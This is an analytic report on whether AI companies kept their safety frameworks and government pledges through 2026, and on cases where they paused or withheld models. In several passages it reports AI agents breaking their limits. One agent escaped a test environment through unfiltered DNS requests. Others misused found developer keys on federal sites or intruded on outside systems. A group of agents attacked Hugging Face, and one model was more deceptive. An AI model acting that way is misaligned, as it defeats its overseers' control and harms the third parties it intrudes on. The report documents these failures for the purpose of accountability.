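OpenAI had expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical, but it did not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that a rewrite was under way, but in September OpenAI was still applying the 2025 thresholds. On November 18 it published separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The safeguards include training models without an internet connection and being able to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. They are much closer to a Critical standard than anything in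 the 2025 framework, but OpenAI published them 11 weeks after releasing Astra.

### The 20% of computing power for superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Although this was a commitment of resources rather than a promise of restraint, computing power used for safety research can't be used to build the next product.

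The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute.

That summer Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". He presented this revised commitment as what OpenAI had said a year earlier. But the original promise was for research on controlling superhuman AI, while the new wording could also cover filtering harmful requests to a chatbot.

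OpenAI has not published the figures that would show whether it kept either version of its 20% computing promise. In August 2026 it estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. That is a substantial amount, but the original promise was for 20% of a different total, the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. That total is small by today's standards, so the company could probably now meet the original promise many times over.

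### Google DeepMind's change from "would" to "may"

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels". In the first version, from May 2024, the company said that if a model came close to a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold further deployment or development" or take other steps to make sure that no model crossed the threshold unprotected. This gave the company some choice of method but still committed it to that outcome.

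In the second version of its framework, from February 4, 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". It also described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did. It therefore gave up its firm promises to pause and to adopt safeguards. Anthropic made a similar change a year later and explained it at much greater length.

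Google DeepMind presented the second version of its safety framework as a step toward stronger security. The new version added detailed security recommendations and a plan for models that might deceive their developers. But the headline did not mention that the promise to pause had become optional, so this is closest to a quiet revision. On the same day, Google removed its promise not to build AI weapons.

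The second version of Google DeepMind's framework also dropped a separate threshold for models that can acquire resources and run copies of themselves. OpenAI moved the same ability to its research list two months later, and Anthropic had already stopped treating it as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The companies' main reason was that the danger was hard to define and measure. The ability once featured prominently in all three frameworks, but it no longer triggers a firm response by itself in any of them.

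Google DeepMind made its framework stricter in the third version, from September 2025. It added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, expanded its rules on models that might resist human control, and extended its safety reviews to some models used only internally. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it is still unclear which body inside the company could stop a deployment that its executives wanted.

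### Meta and xAI

Meta published its first framework on February 3, 2025, a week before the deadline that it and other developers had accepted at a summit in Seoul. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would not release a model that posed a high risk and would stop developing one whose critical risk it could not mitigate.

Meta's rule on stopping was firm, but it set a very high threshold. A model posed a critical risk only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of several catastrophic scenarios. If a rival's model could already do the same, Meta's model would arguably not meet that definition, and the rule would not require Meta to stop.

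Meta has since published a more detailed framework, with provisions on losing control of a model. In an interview for *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the AI Safety Index, said that Meta and Google DeepMind had both pledged to pause unilaterally and had since "voided those commitments entirely". This somewhat overstates Google DeepMind's change, since the second version of its framework still mentioned a pause as an option.

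xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published only a draft by the Seoul deadline. The draft applied to future models that were not yet in development, so it placed no limits on the ones xAI was selling. The company promised a revised version within three months, missed that date in May 2025, and published the framework on August 20.

One of xAI's tests for the risk of losing control of a model was whether it lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to be dishonest. By 2026, xAI had updated its framework, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment, and concluded that the thresholds were effectively non-binding. Because xAI never committed to a response, it can't easily break its promise.

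### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. For the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to June 3. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai also answered a survey. The table compares some of the results with those in the December 2025 edition.

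| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, winter 2025 | Safety framework, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D+ | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
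| Mistral | F | not graded | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached certain red lines. They called this moving the goalposts and wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They were also unimpressed by recent statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive in support of a coordinated pause, since no company had offered to pause first and the proposals did not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

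Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the same edition that urged it to restore its promise to pause. The grade covers how well a company identifies, analyzes, treats and governs risks, so a company can gain more by adding detail than it loses by dropping a commitment. A small change in score can also change the letter grade. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28.

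This index was the basis for the July 2026 public radio story that AI companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols" (*Here & Now*, WBUR, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026). "Quietly" is accurate for Google DeepMind's change from "would" to "may" and for some of OpenAI's new thresholds, but Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pause commitment, and OpenAI announced its escape clause.

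Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers are well known for worrying about advanced AI. A different panel might have graded more generously. The finding about weakened pledges depends less on the choice of reviewers, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

One reviewer, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, went further and said companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's current policy leaves room for that. OpenAI's escape clause is narrower because it applies only if weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

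### Do frameworks have to change as evidence comes in?

The companies generally answer complaints about revisions by saying that nobody knew enough in 2023 or 2024 to write permanent rules. OpenAI described its first thresholds as speculative. It has called its framework a "living document" from the start and now promises to review it at least once a year. Google DeepMind called its first version exploratory and expected it to change significantly. Mistral, which has published no full framework, instead told Axios that its customers can download its models and add their own controls, and that it thinks outside scrutiny of open models is safer than leaving a few companies to decide in private.

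The argument about evidence is a good defense of many of the revisions. OpenAI was right to stop rerunning its tests once it learned that this was a poor way to measure safeguards. But evidence about how dangerous a model is doesn't justify doing less about a model the company has already found to be dangerous. The escape clauses and Google DeepMind's use of "may" are responses to competition. Competition can also be a legitimate reason, but it was just as foreseeable when the companies made their original promises.

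Developers have also disagreed, on much the same evidence, about whether their frameworks should cover persuasion and manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own five months later. In May 2026, OpenAI set risk tiers for "harmful manipulation" in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The EU's code of practice names manipulation among the risks that developers must assess.

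## How well have AI companies kept the pledges they made to governments?

Many AI companies have made promises directly to governments, in addition to writing their own safety frameworks. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody canceled the commitments.

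Most of the eight are promises to do something, such as testing models for dangers, protecting them from theft and publishing reports on them. These restrain a company only in that it shouldn't release a major new model without doing these things.

The July 2023 pledges applied only to models more powerful overall than any model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, a company that released only weaker models had promised nothing about them. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

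### Scoring the 2023 commitments

The White House did not set up a system to monitor the commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to judge compliance from public evidence. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and searched for what the 16 companies had disclosed by December 31, 2024. A company earned a point if its own documents, rather than leaks or press reports, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

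Two of the researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their coauthors. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. For example, what a company must do to count as "advancing privacy" is unclear.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

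| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | OpenAI's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers | 3 | 35% | 3 |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% | 4 |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% | 2 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 2 |
| Label AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% | 4 |
| Publish reports on models | 7 | 64% | 5 |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% | 3 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 2 |
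| All eight | 30 | 53% | 25 |

OpenAI earned full marks for testing because it had used both its own staff and outsiders to attack its models, and had covered every risk on the White House's list. It also earned a point for sharing information with the government, because it had given the US AI Safety Institute access to its models. Anthropic was the only other company to earn that point.

OpenAI scored 25 out of 30 points, or 83.3%. It lost one point because the researchers found no evidence of a program to detect insider threats, and two more for not adequately reporting its flagship model's limitations and the uses the model was suited to. It lost a fourth point on empowering its trust and safety team, which required evidence that such a team existed and had adequate resources or authority. It lost the fifth on helping citizens understand AI, a point that no company earned.

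Because every indicator counts equally, the seven on public reporting count for more than twice as much of the score as the three on protecting model weights. A company that does nothing to protect its weights loses at most 10 percentage points for that. If each commitment counts equally instead, OpenAI's score rises to 85% and the overall average falls to 49%.

The high average for labeling AI-made content is also misleading. Half of the companies didn't make audio or image models, so they got the points automatically. Cohere, which makes text models, earned 4 of its 13 points this way. Without that commitment, its score would fall from 43% to 35% (9 of 26 points). The companies that did make such models still averaged 84%.

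The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The study gives their average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because the researchers gave Palantir no points in the first calculation and full marks in the second. Either way, at least 10 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke a pledge, because only the commitment on public reporting required it to publish anything. A company may protect its weights well without saying how, and publishing too much detail could help a thief. But Wang and colleagues note that at least one company had disclosed each of the three security measures, so others could probably say more than they do.

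Eight companies also scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. These zeros are stronger evidence of a broken promise, because a reward that outsiders can't find out about won't attract many reports. Salesforce, for example, cited its bug bounty program but did not say that the program covered its AI systems.

The researchers scored some other pledges generously. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government agency. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

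The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fit the commitments better. Without scores from before July 2023, nobody can tell how much the promises changed the companies' behavior. King and Lenox could answer that question about Responsible Care from legally required pollution reports, but no comparable law made AI companies report how they tested or protected their models in 2023. So in many cases, nobody can determine whether they kept these commitments.

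### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and xAI.

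The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. This statement of restraint is much stricter than anything in the White House commitments.

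Nine of the 16 had published a framework by the time of the summit, according to METR's list. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Naver published theirs in 2023 or 2024, and Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon followed in February 2025. xAI had only its draft. The list did not include IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu, though some may have published documents that METR did not count.

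A large company can publish a framework with little effort, so this part of the promise hardly tested whether companies would keep their word. Those that missed the deadline faced few consequences, since no government penalized them.

The promise to hold back is harder to judge because each company sets its own thresholds. The companies agreed to seek input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments where appropriate, but a company can set a threshold so high that its models never reach it, or raise the threshold when a model gets close.

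Google DeepMind weakened its promise to pause less than a week before the Paris summit, and Anthropic did the same a year later. Neither appears to have withdrawn from the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for a race with careless rivals. Both could argue that they still comply, since they decide which risks are intolerable. But a government that read the Seoul promise literally would expect them to stop where their policies now let them continue. If they no longer intend to keep that promise, they should tell the governments they made it to.

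### The safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report. Within days, anyone with a free account could use it. In mid-April, Google published a short report that several outside experts found too thin to be useful. It published a fuller one near the end of the month.

Google said it considered the first release experimental and had planned to publish the report when the model became generally available. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models go through rigorous safety checks by its own staff and outsiders such as the UK AI Security Institute.

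Both sides agree on roughly what Google did but disagree about what it had promised. The Seoul signatories agreed to be open about how they were carrying out their commitments and to explain outsiders' role in assessing risks. They set no deadline for reporting on any particular model, so Google has a reasonable defense based on the literal wording.

The White House commitments were more specific and required a report, covering safety tests, for every significant new public release within their scope. They set no deadline either, but a safety report is much less useful if it comes out a month after the public starts using the model. Calling the model "experimental" does little to excuse the delay, since a model that anyone can use poses the same risks whatever the company calls it.

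The episode also shows how quickly a score can go out of date. Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of 2024, gave Google six of the seven points for public reporting. Less than three months after that cutoff, Google released its new flagship model without any report.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name makes the accord sound more ambitious than it is, because "super intelligence" here just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks note in *AISN #83* (2026). Trump prefers that term and that day ordered federal agencies to use it.

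One of the signatories largely wrote the accord. According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), the idea came out of a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, who were sitting next to each other at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support for it.

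Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so some accounts name SpaceX instead. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the text, but neither company signed, as Stan reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

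Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
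2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord's four layers are much like the checks large companies run on their financial accounts. They could help in AI too, since the staff running the controls may not want to tell executives about failures. But a company could have all four layers and still release a dangerous model, because the accord sets no level of risk at which the company has to stop.

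Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The signatories face no penalty for breaking it, though they acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

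Most of the commitments in the voluntary White House AI safety accord add little that is new. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call this a shallow agreement and expect companies to keep it.

The line about hacking is more demanding. Mascellino connects it to incidents that three signatories had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar escapes. These companies already had controls meant to prevent this. If it happens again, the company will have broken its commitment, however many teams and auditors it has. Outsiders may learn of it from the victim even if the company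 stays silent.

### The dates agreed in December

The accord originally had no deadlines. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in October Trump announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Task force members met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on deadlines. One of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, who had spent the winter arguing with Anthropic over its limits on military use.

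The table lists the promises as given in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies have not said what would count as keeping each promise, so the last column gives one reasonable standard.

| Date | Promise | What would count as meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team has a named head and is already checking controls that other staff run. |
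| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The company has signed a contract with a named outside auditor to assess the controls in the accord. |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The company publishes a list of the controls, the risks they cover and a date for each. |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Staff already have to follow written standards, and the company publishes them or the auditor confirms that they exist. |
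| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Directors who are not executives have met and reviewed the company's record on all four layers. |

A letter of intent to an auditor would not be enough, and neither would renaming an existing safety team that runs the controls it is supposed to check. The last promise is that the companies "will aim to have" the committee meet by January 31, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could technically keep that promise even if it held the meeting late or not at all.

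The committee's independence may also be hard to judge. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to check the company's compliance with the accord he drafted.

The companies are also supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", but the signatories and the government have not fully defined these, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The definition should at least cover the cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats listed in the accord. If each company chooses its own areas, it could leave out the ones where its models do worst. Stan also notes that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could hire one on time and wait years for a report.

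### The Paris Call and how the four texts compare

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

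| Text | Clearest promise | Deadline | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Publish a report on each significant new model | None | Whether the reports and bug bounties exist, but not how well the company protects its weights |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework, and stop if risks stay above its thresholds | February 2025 for the framework, none for the rest | Whether the framework exists and what it contains, but often not whether a model crossed a threshold |
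| White House accord, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026, and January 31, 2027 | Whether the company has named an auditor, but not what the auditor finds unless someone publishes it |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Share alerts about serious incidents | None | Whether a company shared an alert, if the incident becomes public some other way |

The accord now has the most precise dates of the four, and by February 2027 it should be clear whether the companies have done at least some of what they promised. But companies have accepted deadlines only for setting up procedures and publishing documents. Only the Seoul promise to stop could force a company to give up a model, and it has no agreed threshold.

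The phrase "where appropriate" makes the Paris Call especially hard to check. A company that skips outside testing can say testing wasn't appropriate, and nobody could prove otherwise from the wording alone.

As a low-effort improvement, Wang and colleagues suggested in 2025 that, about six months after signing, each company publicly report what it had done to meet each commitment. They also wanted governments to state in advance what evidence would be enough. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its voluntary commitments to its actions, though the researchers did not accept such pages as proof of compliance. Neither the accord nor the December timetable requires a public report of this kind. The board committees will review compliance first, and the companies can decide how much of the result to publish.

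## Have AI companies held back when it cost them something?

Several AI companies have held back a model or stopped a training run, usually without having promised to. Such a decision is better evidence of what a company will sacrifice than a signed commitment, provided the company wanted to go ahead and stopped for the reason it gave. Anthropic's refusal to supply Claude for two military uses meets both conditions fairly well. The cases below, in which companies withheld models or stopped training them, are harder to judge.

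| Case | Trigger | Length | Likely cost | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2, 2019 | Fear of fake news and spam | Almost nine months | Very small | Everything, because the full model was either public or not |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Skill at hacking | No fixed end | Wider sales of its best model | The limited access, and some of the skill |
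| OpenAI, largest training run, August 2026 | Hugging Face break-in, signs of danger in Astra | Until August 28 | Later releases | The break-in, but not the pause |
| OpenAI, newest models, September 2026 | An agent's escape from a test environment | Open-ended | One abandoned training run | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unauthorized behavior | Successor released in November | Some weeks without an upgrade | That the model did not come out |
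| Anthropic, next model, November 2026 | None, according to the company | At least six weeks | Part of its lead | Almost nothing so far |

As far as outsiders know, the company decided alone each time, and no regulator or auditor could have forced it to stop.

### Withholding a finished model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI at first released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

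OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, and the announcement brought it far more attention than an ordinary release would have. Critics accused it of exaggerating the danger and of making its results hard to check. The delay also improved safety less than OpenAI had hoped. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published a model of the same size, built with about $50,000 of computing power.

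The following year OpenAI also kept GPT-3's weights private, but it sold access to the model. Withholding the weights now helped the company make money, so it was no longer much of a sacrifice.

Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it withheld its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public. The model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, many of which maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, it was the first model to break into the institute's small, weakly defended test network, which supported the claim about its skill.

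Anthropic could have sold the model much more widely, and the restriction gave its rivals time to catch up. But the restriction also brought publicity and close ties to large customers, and running a model of that size for millions of people is expensive. The net cost is hard to estimate and may have been modest.

The government requested some of the other restrictions that year. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 customer by customer because of security concerns, according to Stan (2026), *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. The administration also asked for restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5. Complying with these requests is not evidence that either company would have held back without them.

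### OpenAI stops training twice

After the Hugging Face break-in and the early warnings about Astra, OpenAI said in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to bring its safeguards up to standard, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Altman said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

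Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the pause was only partial, with smaller training runs and evaluations continuing. Altman said that new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later releases, according to 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after announcing the pause.

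OpenAI still had commercial reasons not to pause. 刘 cites reports that the company's revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed.

On September 25 OpenAI paused work again, this time more broadly. It suspended training and evaluation of its newest models, and any work in which those models used tools, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running.

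The trigger was an escape five days earlier. An agent that was supposed to look up information in a closed test environment tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then found that the environment did not properly filter DNS requests, which turn a website's name into an address, and used them to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

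The affected run's training already penalized escapes like this one, but OpenAI still decided not to restart the run and to begin a new one with more work on alignment. By abandoning the run, OpenAI lost at least some of the computing power it had used, though outsiders can't tell how much.

OpenAI was also under public pressure. Hours before the pause, it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Some had found developer keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education, all of which turned out to be public. Others had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that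 it expected to pause again in future.

Both agencies made public statements about what the agents had done to their systems, but nobody outside OpenAI could see whether its training had stopped. After the August pause, some Chinese commenters suggested that "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for training runs that were going badly. Outsiders would find that hard to detect, because a failed run and a cautious pause look the same to them. The disclosed incidents make a cover story less likely in OpenAI's case, since a company trying to save face would not invent them.

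### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive.

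This is probably OpenAI's best example of holding back at its own expense. Customers pay for agents that don't give up, so the company was withholding a model partly because of a trait that would have helped sell it. The cost was limited, though, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI also stood to benefit from looking responsible, because it made the announcement the day before Altman and other executives went to the White House to sign the accord on safety.

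A shortage of computing power may have made it easier to wait. On September 11 OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because Astra was using so much capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company that can't serve all its customers has less to gain from launching another model. Safety may also have been a reason, since OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

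### Rival labs endorse a slower pace

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI still disagreed publicly about slowing down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", should set the rules.

They moved closer on September 12, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked as a group, with some sacrificing themselves so that others could succeed. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar motives could take over much of the internet.

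Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models are far more informative, so an extra year or two of study could now greatly reduce the risk. The plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
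2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators and did not need to wait for a law before acting on safety.

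Altman had also decided that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That could be an expensive sacrifice, but slow revenue growth and a quarterly loss of $12.3 billion would have been good reasons to postpone a share sale anyway.

David Sacks, a former Trump official who later helped to present the White House accord, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, they were seeking "regulatory capture" or staging an election-season stunt. Trump offered no support for coordination, telling reporters later that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

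### Did the labs slow down?

AI companies' release schedules show little sign of restraint. Three of the four labs whose leaders called for a slower pace on September 12 had launched new flagship models before the end of November. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Three weeks earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on the firm's overall index, nine points above its predecessor, although only selected users could try it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

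The data on capabilities point the same way but are less precise. In November OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict unseen text. METR used it to calculate that the models' error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. That comparison covers most of the year, so it can't show whether OpenAI's progress slowed in the autumn.

None of this proves that anyone broke a promise. A lab plans and trains its models months before it releases them, so most of the models that came out in October and November were probably well under way by September 12. Any slowdown in training would show up mainly in 2027. The leaders also did not set a maximum rate of progress. Amodei wrote that progress "will still seem fast" and that pacing did not mean halting training, which is compatible with almost any release schedule.

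The labs' actions varied widely. OpenAI stopped training and shelved a model within about two weeks of the statements. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators and later delayed its next model. Both therefore at least partly answered Sacks's dare. Google endorsed the same essay but then released models unusually quickly, and if it gave anything up, it has not made that public.

OpenAI cites competition as its reason for not doing more. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in a company post that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, and they described OpenAI's own pause as costly, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. They proposed requiring all developers to show that their safeguards work before their AI passes agreed levels of ability, but left open where those levels should be.

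### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, nine months after dropping its original pause commitment, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented the delay as one of several first steps toward rules that should eventually become law. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that it would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

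Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. The essay recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's trial wait is less than a quarter of the minimum it wants for everyone.

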